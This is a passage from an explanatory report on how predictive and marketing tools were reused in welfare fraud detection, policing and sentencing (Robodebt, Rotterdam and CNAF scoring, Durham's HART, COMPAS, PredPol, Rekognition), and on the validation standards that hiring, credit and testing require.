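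HMRC and Concentrix ended the contract in November 2016, and the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for Parliament, later called it a catastrophic failure. Yet the contract had saved an estimated £193 million, and HMRC had paid Concentrix £32.5 million. These figures do not include the harm to claimants who, by Concentrix's account, went six to eight weeks without money before getting their tax credits back. By mid-December 2016, HMRC had paid them £86,815 in compensation.

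HMRC took the work back from the private sector but kept matching data. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* describes a later scheme in which HMRC used airline travel records to look for parents who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks while claiming child benefit. HMRC wrongly suspended payments to more than 17,000 families, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had not considered how the scheme would affect claimants.

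### Averaged incomes in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no trained model. The welfare agency based many benefits on a person's fortnightly income, but the tax office recorded annual income. Officials could divide the annual figure by 26 and compare the result with what the person had reported. For years they treated a large difference mainly as a reason to investigate, and an officer would usually look for payslips before setting a debt. From 2015 the government automated the process and treated the average as proof of a person's earnings unless they could supply other evidence.

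Suppose a casual worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, and claims a benefit only while out of work. Under simplified rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The worker earns A$13,000 over the year, an average of A$500 a fortnight.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$500 |
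| Benefit due each fortnight | A$600 | A$400 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$5,200 |
| Benefit paid | A$7,800 | A$7,800 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$2,600 |

The worker reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of A$2,600. Averaging would give the right answer for someone who earned A$500 every fortnight. But many people claim benefits because their work is irregular, so averaging was least reliable for the people the agency was likely to check. If the agency had used the calculation only to choose which files to review, it would have asked this worker for payslips. Once the agency used it to set the debt, a worker who could no longer get payslips from an old employer might have to pay.

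A Royal Commission, a high-level public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the inquiry's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". RNZ (2025) reported that the inquiry also found the scheme had caused several suicides.

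In November 2020 the government settled a class action by agreeing to repay A$751 million that it had collected unlawfully, with A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. New evidence from the Royal Commission led to an appeal, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Law Society Journal's *Historic $475m Robodebt settlement to compensate victims for crude and cruel scheme* reports that the court can also award up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and A$60 million for administration. RNZ put the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. Only people who registered can receive a payment from the new settlement, and late registration closed on 15 May 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

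### Risk scores in Rotterdam

Rotterdam took a method that businesses commonly use to predict customer behavior and trained it on the city's own welfare records. From 2017 the city used a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for possible fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), a group of investigative journalists, the model had 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills. *Rotterdam risk scores* explains that the model used gradient-boosted decision trees, which are many small sets of yes-or-no questions built one after another, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

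The training data came from 12,707 past investigations (PS News, 2023). That is only about 40 for each input, so a model can easily pick up chance patterns. The selective labels problem arose here too. Unless the city had chosen whom to investigate at random, the model could learn from earlier officials' suspicions as well as from claimants' behaviour.

A high score could lead to an investigation, but it did not by itself stop anyone's benefit. Some people only had to hand over bank statements or proof of address. Others had home visits in which investigators went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes, according to Lighthouse Reports. Small errors found this way could result in large repayment demands or the end of a person's benefit.

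Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, after outside auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results. The city later gave the journalists the model and its training data, which is rare. They rebuilt the system and found that it was inaccurate and discriminated by gender and ethnicity. The city discontinued the model in 2023, according to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*. They argue that the city could have identified the biases before using the model, by examining its categories and their history in the Dutch welfare system.

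### Risk scores in France

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores people on a much larger scale. Its model analyses data on more than 32 million people and produces over 13 million scores a month, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). La Quadrature, a digital rights group that is suing the agency, says that being unemployed, having a low income or receiving a disability benefit can raise a person's score.

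In an earlier version of the model, each characteristic had a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89. The member of parliament Couturier explained in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF* that the model added up the coefficients that applied to a person and converted the total into a score from 0 to 1. If the agency used the logistic function, the standard conversion for models of this kind, a characteristic with the highest coefficient multiplied the estimated odds of a problem by about 2.4, and one with the lowest cut them by more than half.

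CNAF introduced a new version of the model in January 2026 and published its source code. The agency changed how it collected income data during the period the model covers, so the new version calculates one score for the months before the change and another for the months after, then combines them. La Quadrature du Net (2026) describes these steps in a court filing. CNAF left gender and nationality out of the model, but other inputs may be correlated with them.

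The model looks for people the agency has overpaid, not those it has underpaid. When members of CNAF's ethics committee asked about this, the agency replied that claimants or local offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments, compared with 40% of overpayments (CNAF). That is a good reason to spend more effort on overpayments, but an overpayment is not the same as fraud. People whose work or family circumstances often change have more to report, and so more chances to make an honest mistake.

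CNAF also uses its data in a way closer to marketing. In a footnote to its account of the new model, it mentions campaigns aimed at people who may be missing out on benefits, such as an income supplement for low-paid workers. A letter sent to the wrong person does little harm, whereas a wrongly targeted check on a claimant takes up their time and may put a payment at risk.

Fifteen organisations, including Amnesty International France, took CNAF to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on 15 October 2024. They argue that the scoring algorithm breaks data protection law and discriminates. Ten more organisations had joined by January 2026, when the case was still pending. The coalition wants the court to ban the algorithm.

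### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam set out to avoid these problems. Its model, Smart Check, assessed new welfare applications and was designed to replace a caseworker's first screening. It used 15 inputs, none of which directly stated an applicant's gender or race, according to Lighthouse Reports. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which largely adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. If the model flagged an application, investigators could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home, but the application was not automatically rejected.

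Amsterdam tested Smart Check for bias, found some and revised the model. It then ran a pilot on real applications. According to its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for its people. Some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women. The city concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective and abandoned it, according to an article by MIT Technology Review and its partners on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website.

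The journalists who studied Smart Check asked whether a risk-scoring algorithm can ever be fair. One pilot in one city cannot answer that, since a different model or better data might have done well. The pilot is evidence, though, that careful work before launch may not be enough. Van Schie and colleagues may be right that a close look at Rotterdam's categories would have exposed its biases, but Amsterdam looked for bias, corrected what it found, and still got biased results on live applications.

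Unlike the systems in the other cases, Smart Check was built for this one task, so its failure did not come from reusing a tool from another field. A purpose-built model still needs local validation. Amsterdam tested Smart Check in a pilot and acted on the result before using the system routinely. Telangana and Australia learned about their systems' errors largely through court cases and inquiries, after people had lost food or paid debts they did not owe.

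### The case for scoring claimants

Error and fraud cost the British tax credit system about £2.3 billion in 2010–11, or 8.1% of what it paid out. HMRC had 1,500 front-line staff checking claims and estimated in 2013 that it would need over 1,000 more to reach its target. Its chief executive, Jon Thompson, told a parliamentary committee that the government had received about £270 million for the roughly £27 million it spent on Concentrix. Auditors later gave a less favourable estimate. Thompson also said that the rate of error and fraud had fallen to 4.8%, but National Audit Office figures show that it was already 4.7% in 2013–14, before Concentrix started work, so the contract does not explain the fall.

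Ranjan, the Telangana official, said that the older in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. Critics of Samagra Vedika can accept this and still object to cancelling a card before anyone has visited the family, because a system can limit corruption by recording how each official decides.

The main alternative to scoring is to check people at random, which also burdens those who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 10% of claims contain an error and an agency can check 1,000 of them. Random checks will find about 100 errors and bother about 900 people whose claims are correct. If a model can pick a group in which 30% of claims contain an error, the same 1,000 checks will find about 300 errors and bother about 700 people whose claims are correct. Targeting is therefore better, provided that the model is this accurate and inspectors treat a flag only as a reason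 to look.

But targeting also puts the burden repeatedly on the same kinds of people, whereas random checks spread it evenly. The French agency's own ethics advisers have taken this objection seriously. According to minutes from November 2025, their working group warned that CNAF will find it hard to avoid a debate about random checks, and that a court might treat a score as an automated decision if it largely determines the outcome, even when a person is involved.

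An agency can combine the two methods by reserving some of its checks for a random sample. Those checks would find fewer errors, but the agency could use them to test whether its model was better than chance and whether it was flagging some groups more often than their errors justified.

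## How did marketing profiles and planning tools reach police and courts?

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used Experian's Mosaic marketing profiles to plan crime prevention years before it put them into a model that scored people under arrest. Judges elsewhere received scores from a tool for managing prisoners and people on probation. Police forces adopted a model of earthquake aftershocks, a general image-recognition service, and location data that phone apps collect for advertisers.

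### From neighbourhood marketing to custody suites

Mosaic sorts British postcodes and households into types by how their residents probably live. *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, traces it to Richard Webber, who studied urban deprivation in the 1970s. Webber left academia for marketing and developed Mosaic at Experian, which released it in 1986. The method had moved from social research to advertising before any police force bought it.

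Police first used Mosaic for planning. Experian's *Mosaic*, a 2008 case study, describes how researchers matched the answers of 23,000 households in a national crime survey to 52 Mosaic types. Crime levels were up to ten times higher in some types than in others. Forces in Devon and Durham then tried using the types to decide where to send officers, or where to warn elderly residents about letting strangers in. Devon's police wanted the targeting methods that worked for banks and retailers. This kind of planning needs an average for a neighbourhood, and sending a warning leaflet to the wrong street does little harm.

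In mid-2016, researchers from the University of Cambridge installed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) at Durham Constabulary. It forecast whether a person under arrest would offend over the next two years, and how seriously. "High risk" meant a new serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence. "Moderate risk" meant only less serious offences, and "low risk" meant none.

A custody officer could use the forecast when deciding how to handle the suspect. The moderate-risk group mattered most because its members could join Checkpoint, a programme that offered help such as drug treatment. People who completed it avoided prosecution. High-risk suspects were not eligible, according to *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, by the criminal justice campaign group Fair Trials. Someone forecast as high risk could therefore lose the chance to avoid a criminal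 record.

### How HART made a forecast

HART was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Its developers built 509 trees using about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012 and 34 inputs. Each tree was built from a random selection of the records and inputs, and it put a suspect in one of the three classes. The forecast was the class assigned by the most trees.

*Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) gives the example of a 34-year-old man. Of HART's 509 trees, 198 classed him as low risk, 196 as moderate and 115 as high. HART forecast low risk, although 311 trees had put him in a higher class.

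Most of the inputs described past offences, but two, the first part of the postcode and the Mosaic code, described where the suspect lived. The Mosaic code was limited to the 28 most common types in County Durham.

Durham's priority was to avoid forecasting low risk for someone who would go on to commit a serious offence, and it accepted more false alarms as a result. A developer can build this preference into a random forest by, for example, giving each tree extra cases of the outcome that matters most. The model's developers estimated that 1.80% of all cases were people forecast as high risk who committed no offence, and 0.82% were people forecast as low risk who committed a serious one, a ratio of about 2.2 to 1. Because the judgement about which error was more harmful was part of the model, an officer who disagreed with it could not simply choose another threshold.

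### What the validation found

Urwin was head of criminal justice at Durham Constabulary, and Geoffrey Barnes, who developed HART with the force, supervised the thesis. It tested the model on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, none of which the developers had used.

| HART's forecast | Serious offence | Only less serious offences | No offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
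| Moderate risk | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% |
| Low risk | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% |

*Share of all 14,882 custody events, by what happened in the following two years. Source: Urwin.*

HART put 62.8% of cases in the right class, compared with the 68.5% its developers had estimated. Calling everyone moderate risk would have been right 48% of the time, so the model had some predictive value. It did much worse on the cases that worried the police most. Only 33.8% of high-risk forecasts were followed by a serious offence, and HART identified 52.7% of the people who committed one, down from an estimated 72.6%. Urwin suggests that the fall was partly due to a rise in serious offending after the period covered by the training data.

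Press reports made HART look more accurate. ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* put the accuracy of high-risk forecasts at 88% and of low-risk forecasts at 98%. These numbers seem to come from looser measures. In Urwin's figures, about 88% of high-risk forecasts were followed by an offence of some kind, and about 98% of low-risk forecasts were not followed by a serious one. Under HART's own definitions, 33.8% of high-risk forecasts and 78.6% of low-risk forecasts were correct.

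Barnes also used the 98% figure, telling the University of Cambridge that the system was "98% accurate at avoiding this most dangerous form of error". But 88% of suspects committed no serious offence, so even a low-risk label given at random would usually have avoided that error. The figure also leaves out suspects forecast as moderate risk. HART forecast low risk in 108 of the roughly 1,765 cases followed by a serious offence. It forecast moderate risk in about 726 (41%), which would have put those suspects in the group that Checkpoint was meant for.

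A recorded "offence" was also less certain than the word suggests, because it was based on an arrest. Urwin examined three people whom HART had forecast as low risk but who were then recorded as committing a serious offence. Police took no further action against two of them, and a court found the third not guilty. One of the three lived outside Durham and had a conviction elsewhere that was missing from HART's data, which came only from the force's own records.

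### Compared with custody officers

In autumn 2016 Durham's officers made their own forecasts for 888 suspects without seeing HART's. Their forecasts matched the model's 56% of the time. HART rated 15% of the suspects as high risk and the officers only 6%. Both rated the same suspect as high risk in fewer than 2% of cases.

A later study followed people arrested between September 2016 and October 2017 for two years. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. For low-risk forecasts, HART was right 78.8% of the time and the officers 66.5%. Fair Trials compared HART's overall result to flipping a coin, though the comparison is inexact because HART had three classes rather than two. The more serious criticism is that such a complicated model beat the officers by less than two percentage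 points. Barnes replied that HART applied the same rules to everyone, which a changing group of officers could not do.

### The Mosaic input

Big Brother Watch's *Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions* (2018) revealed that Durham police had paid Experian £25,913 for Mosaic. Its 66 categories had names such as "Disconnected Youth" and "Asian Heritage". Experian built them from sources including the census, benefit records, exam results, energy use and data from a pregnancy advice website. Mosaic described the homes of the "Asian Heritage" group as "inexpensive, close-packed Victorian terraces".

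HART did not use ethnicity as an input, but a category like "Asian Heritage" could partly stand in for it. It is unclear whether this happened in Durham, because that category may not have been among the county's 28 most common types.

Experian replied that it built Mosaic mostly from consumer surveys and public data, and never shared facts about individuals. *Big Brother Watch highlights police force's 'chilling' use of Experian's profiling tool* (2018) also quotes an Experian spokesman saying that the names rested "on information, not on stereotypes". This answers part of the privacy complaint, but it makes the problem with HART clearer, which is that police were using a description of an area's typical residents to help decide how to treat an individual who lived there.

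Urwin, responding for the police, said the force had bought Mosaic to understand its communities and improve its contact with them. Urwin confirmed that the first version of HART used the Mosaic code, but stressed that the custody sergeant made the final decision. The force itself had therefore put the product to a new use.

The validation tested all 34 inputs together, so it could not show whether Mosaic belonged in the model. To measure what Mosaic added, the developers would have had to train a second forest without it and compare the two models' errors on the 2013 cases. Urwin wrote that an extra input usually improves accuracy, though perhaps only slightly, and that a force has to weigh the benefit against any bias. Even a clear improvement would not have been enough to justify including Mosaic, because HART predicted arrests rather than crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' work on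 label bias shows that a neighbourhood field can improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of crime worse.

HART's developers knew about part of this danger. In *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes (2018) warned that the two postcode inputs could create a feedback loop between patrols and arrest records. They planned to remove one of these inputs. They also proposed a checklist for police forces to assess whether an algorithm's groupings are too broad and whether its rate of false positives is justified.

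Durham dropped Mosaic less than three weeks after the 2018 report, as Big Brother Watch (2019) learned through a freedom of information request. Experian renamed some categories, changing "Asian Heritage" to "Large Family Living". Thompson reports that Durham stopped using HART altogether in September 2020 because of the work needed to keep it up to date and meet legal and ethical standards. Fair Trials gives the end date as 2021 and says HART had assessed 12,200 people by then.

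Experian still sells Mosaic to British public bodies. *Citizen Insight, Segmentation (Mosaic) & Visualisation* (Experian, 2025) describes a transport authority that used it to tailor messages to different kinds of traveller, which is close to what Mosaic was built for. Police forces that want to build their own models still have no national guidance for doing so, according to *RUDI* (Sayer, Polajnar and Spence, 2025).

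### A corrections tool in the sentencing court

The American company Northpointe, now called Equivant, designed COMPAS to help prison and probation services decide how closely to supervise people and what treatment to offer them. The tool uses a person's criminal record and a long questionnaire to score the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. If a score leads to the wrong supervision plan, the service can change the plan.

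In Wisconsin the scores also went into the reports that judges read before sentencing. *Machine Bias* (2016), an article by the news organisation ProPublica, describes the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in the county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's high COMPAS scores and imposed two years in state prison.

Tim Brennan, who created COMPAS, testified at a later hearing that he had not designed it for sentencing and had wanted to stay away from the courts. He had since become more open to its use there, but did not want a decision to rest on the score alone. The judge reduced the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS.

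The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of risk scores in sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis, sentenced to six years in prison, argued that he could not challenge his score because the company that produced it kept the formula secret. The court upheld the sentence because the judge had given other reasons for it. But it ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

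The court also required written warnings in any report that contains a COMPAS score. These tell the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors
- the score describes groups, and cannot identify a particular person as high risk
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- some studies had asked whether it rates too many people from minorities as high risk
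- its developers intended it for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The warnings accurately describe the change of use but leave judges to decide how much weight to give a score. The limit on using scores is also hard to apply. The court allowed judges to use COMPAS to find low-risk offenders who could safely stay out of prison. If two offenders are otherwise similar and a judge keeps only the one with a low score out of prison, the other is in effect imprisoned because of their score.

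ProPublica also compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups are rearrested at different rates.

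Suppose police rearrest 500 of every 1,000 people in one group and 300 of every 1,000 in another. In each group, a tool flags 60% of those who will be rearrested, and 60% of its flags are correct. In the first group, it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second, it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, a rate of 17%. Researchers have proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot give both groups the same share of correct flags, the same false positive rate and the same share of missed rearrests all at once. A court therefore has to decide which inequality matters more.

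The scores may not have been very informative. Gizmodo cites a 2018 Dartmouth College study that found COMPAS was about as accurate as people guessing from far fewer facts.

### An earthquake model for burglary

Burglars often return to the same street, so one burglary makes others nearby more likely for a while, much as a large earthquake makes further ones nearby more likely. The mathematician George Mohler and several colleagues therefore adapted an aftershock model to crime, and in 2012 a company called PredPol began selling software based on the idea. Kent Police used it from 2013 to 2018, according to Big Brother Watch's *Written evidence (NTL0037)*.

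The software divides a city into squares about 150 metres wide. In a simple form of the model, the expected rate of crime in one square at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's usual rate, and the sum covers every earlier crime there, at times tᵢ. On average, each crime sets off θ more, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. Statisticians call such a process *self-exciting* because each event raises the chance of others. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary adds 0.02 expected crimes a day at first and about 0.007 ten days later. The software ranks the squares by expected rate and shows officers which to patrol.

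PredPol had better early evidence than many repurposed tools. In a field trial published in 2015, Mohler and colleagues compared its model's forecasts with those of police analysts in Los Angeles and Kent. The model correctly predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. In Los Angeles, the researchers chose at random which forecasts officers received each day. Patrols that followed the model reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that followed the analysts had no significant effect. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol, but random assignment makes the trial much stronger evidence than a vendor's accuracy figure.

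In 2023 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, examined 23,631 predictions that Geolitica, formerly PredPol, made for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a later report of the predicted type of crime. Each prediction covered one small square during one shift, so a low hit rate is not surprising, and the squares might still have had more crime than others. But a patrol based on such a prediction will nearly always find nothing, so the prediction gives officers almost no reason to suspect the people they meet there.

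The comparison with earthquakes also fails because the data are collected differently. A seismometer records a tremor whether or not anyone expects one, but police record more of some crimes where they patrol more. Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed the possible effect in 2016 by running a published version of the algorithm on drug arrests in Oakland, California. It sent simulated patrols mainly to areas that police had already targeted, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more widely.

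PredPol answered that it did not forecast drug crime. This is a fair reply, because victims report most burglaries and car thefts, so records of those crimes depend less on patrols. A 2018 analysis of the Los Angeles trial by Jeffrey Brantingham, one of PredPol's founders, and two colleagues found no significant change in the racial mix of people arrested. This is reassuring about the trial, but the analysis could not show whether arrests in those areas were already unequal.

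### An image service and its default setting

Amazon launched Rekognition in 2016 as an online service that any software developer could use to label objects in pictures or compare faces. A face search compares a new photo with stored ones and returns those whose similarity exceeds a threshold, which Amazon set at 80% by default.

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition with that default to compare photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots. It wrongly matched 28 members. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

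The test involved more than 13 million comparisons. If each of the 28 misidentified members had one false match, the service made one false match in about 480,000 comparisons, but it still linked 5% of all members to someone else's mugshot. A very small error rate can affect many people when a database is large, as with the matching of welfare records in Telangana.

Amazon replied that a threshold of 80% was suitable for pictures of hot dogs or chairs, but that police should use a much higher one. It first recommended 95% and later 99%. It said it had repeated the test at 99% with a collection of more than 850,000 faces and found no false matches. Amazon was right that the threshold should depend on the use, but the setting stayed at 80% for any police force that did not change it. A higher threshold also misses more true matches, which gives police a reason to lower it.

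The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early customer of Amazon's face comparison tool, told reporters in 2019 that it did not use a similarity threshold. Investigators looked at the closest matches, however weak. Amazon banned police from using the tool in June 2020, at first for a year and then indefinitely.

### Location data from advertising

Many phone apps send the phone's location and advertising ID to companies that sell ad space. A shop can then advertise to people nearby, and if the location is wrong, someone sees an irrelevant ad. Data brokers collect the location records and sell them, including to firms that supply police.

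404 Media, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had bought access to Webloc, a Penlink tool that draws on location data from hundreds of millions of phones. In January 2026, the site reported that a Webloc user can mark an area on a map, see which phones were there and follow one of them to the place where it probably stays overnight. The same month, ICE asked companies what other advertising and location data they could supply for investigations.

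In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. Government agencies have argued that the ruling does not apply to data that anyone can buy. Opponents answer that purchased records reveal the same movements.

Location data from phone apps has gaps that matter in an investigation but hardly matter to an advertiser. It covers only phones with apps that share their location, and the recorded position can be too imprecise to distinguish one home from the next. Even an accurate record shows only where a phone was, so an officer who traces a phone to a block of flats still has to find out who was carrying it.

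## What proof did each field require, and why did it not follow the tools?

Marketing has a stricter test of whether a prediction is useful than most fields that borrowed its tools. A marketer usually starts with *lift*, the response rate among the people a model selects divided by the rate among everyone. In the earlier mailing example, the top tenth of households responded at 6% and all households at 2%, a lift of 3. But lift does not show that the letters caused the orders, so a careful marketer also runs a controlled trial.

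Suppose the company mails letters to a random half of those 10,000 households, and 300 of the 5,000 place an order. If 200 of the other 5,000 order without a letter, the letters produced only 100 extra orders. Those orders earn 4,000 and the letters cost 5,000, so the company loses money even though the model ranks households well. No law requires such trials, but companies run them because they bear the losses themselves.

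### What each field asks for

| Field | Proof expected | Who owes it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Lift, and ideally a controlled trial of extra revenue | Nobody, by law | The company's own interest |
| Hiring (US) | Evidence that the procedure is related to the job | Employer | A much lower selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group |
| Credit (US) | A comparison of good and bad applicants, repeated periodically | Lender | Using an applicant's age in a score |
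| Bank models (US) | Validation and monitoring, as unenforceable guidance | Bank | Using a model in an important part of the business |
| Psychological testing | Evidence for each proposed use | Test developer, or the user for a new use | A new use or interpretation |
| Criminal justice | Local validation, mostly by custom | Usually the agency | Often nothing |
| Welfare | Lawful reasons and a chance to appeal, with no statistical standard | Agency | A decision against a claimant |

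The most detailed rules are those for hiring. In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which apply to anything an employer uses to choose among candidates. They address *disparate impact*, which occurs when a practice puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. As a rule of thumb, the agencies look for a group whose selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. The employer must then have evidence of validity, which can take three forms:

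- *Criterion validity* means that scores are statistically related to performance in the job.
- *Content validity* means that the test is a fair sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist.
- *Construct validity* means that the test measures a trait and that the trait matters for the job.

Content validity is not enough for a test of a general trait such as personality. An employer using the personality scores sold to sales teams would therefore have needed one of the other two kinds of evidence.

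An employer can borrow a criterion study from another employer or a test publisher on three conditions. The study must clearly show that the test is valid, workers in the two jobs must do substantially the same main tasks, and the study must have examined fairness to the groups in the borrower's labour market, where such evidence is available. Sales brochures, testimonials and the number of other users do not count as evidence of validity. These conditions would have exposed many cases in hiring where a tool was put to a new use, because a study of how well a tool helps people write sales emails does not measure performance in another job.

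The Guidelines may not last much longer. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion of 9 June, concludes that their validation rules are unlawful. Title VII is the main federal law against discrimination at work. In the department's view, employers need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and tests are presumed to be related to the job. The department argues that nearly every hiring method affects some group more than another, so the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. That pressure is real, but validation can also relieve it, because an employer that can show its test predicts performance has a defence without changing anyone's result.

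CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* reports that the opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts. Rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII, which requires an employer to show that a practice with a disparate impact is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". But the federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its rules, effective 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

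American credit law sets a validation standard for scoring systems, but the standard matters mainly for systems that use an applicant's age as a predictive factor. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, allows this use of age only in a system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound." To meet that definition, the system's developers must compare creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period and use accepted statistical methods, and the system must be revalidated periodically. A lender may buy such a system from another company, but must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. A lender whose score ignores age can fall short of the definition without breaking the rule on age.

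Bank supervisors used to fill some of this gap with guidance on model risk. They replaced the 2011 version on 17 April 2026. The new guidance still covers validation, including for models bought from vendors, and warns that practices suited to one bank may not suit another that uses a model for a different purpose. But supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to comply, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, one of those supervisors. The guidance does not cover generative AI, and the bulletin also withdrew a 1997 text on examining credit-scoring models.

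The joint Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing address a change of use most directly. Anyone who uses a test score in a way that nobody has validated must justify the new use and, if necessary, collect new evidence. Because this requirement is a professional standard rather than a law, it does little to constrain a software company that does not consider its product a test.

In criminal justice, researchers and agencies generally accept that a risk tool should be tested on the local population, but few general rules require it. Some agencies have used a tool for years before anyone did this, as with COMPAS in Wisconsin. Developers built the Ohio Risk Assessment System from a small sample of Ohio defendants, and agencies now use it across the United States. A larger sample does not solve the problem. The Public Safety Assessment drew on 1.5 million cases from about 300 places,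 yet some places that use it have a violent reoffending rate less than a tenth of that in the original cases. A threshold chosen for those cases will lead courts in these places to detain too many people.

Welfare agencies answer mainly to administrative law. A court asks whether the agency had legal authority, considered the right facts and gave the claimant a fair chance to respond. Such a review can stop a bad system, as it did in Australia, where the welfare agency unlawfully set debts by averaging incomes. But an agency can give reasons and hear appeals without measuring how often its software is wrong.

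### Why the evidence was missing

Most of these rules put the duty on the buyer, who often lacks the information to carry it out. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer remains responsible even when it relies on a publisher's study. The employer knows how its workers perform, while the vendor knows how the model works and how it scored other companies' applicants. Neither can do a complete study alone, but the vendor can still sell the tool without one.

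Organisations also avoided the question of proof by calling a tool "decision support". Durham's police, for example, stressed that the custody sergeant made the final decision. If a score is only one factor among several, nobody has to show that it is good enough to decide a case, and it is hard to tell which mistakes it caused. Yet human review may do little to correct a score's errors. Doctors who reviewed the patients chosen by a score that predicted cost corrected only a small part of its racial bias. The label makes less legal difference in hiring, because the Guidelines cover any procedure an employer uses as a basis for a decision, including one that only sorts applications for a recruiter.

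Vendors' claims to secrecy kept outsiders from doing the missing validation. The company behind COMPAS would not reveal how it weighed its inputs, and Telangana's exact matching rules are still unknown. Companies have a legitimate interest in preventing rivals from copying their products, but an evaluator can often test a tool without seeing its formula, as Rhea and colleagues did with the personality scores. The evaluator does need access to run the tool and records of what happened to the people it scored.

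Public bodies often bought the tools as they would buy other software. But buying one is also a policy decision, because the developer has chosen what to predict and may have chosen which errors matter more. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that agencies often don't realise they are delegating policy. Reusing a product the organisation already has is even less likely to prompt questions. Durham's police said they had bought Mosaic to understand their communities, and adding it to HART may not have needed a new contract.

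In other cases, evidence existed but measured the wrong thing. Actuaries had compared health-risk tools by how well they predicted cost, so hospitals could not learn from those comparisons how well the tools found the sickest patients. HireVue's published AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.81 across industries, and the accompanying paper described anything above 0.60 as distinguishing between two groups "fairly well". Wang and colleagues found that the paper gave no evidence for that standard. Even an AUC of 0.81 is useful only to the extent that the employer's records identify good performance accurately.

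Some organisations did test a tool for its new use, mostly when they would bear the losses from its mistakes. Freddie Mac compared credit scores with foreclosures before it recommended a threshold for mortgages. Car insurers commissioned new models and tested them against claims. Employers who checked credit files and agencies that matched welfare records went much longer without comparable studies, and applicants and claimants bore much of the harm from errors. The studies were possible, and this pattern suggests they were missing mainly because the organisations that could have paid for them had little reason to.

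### Who answers for a hiring tool?

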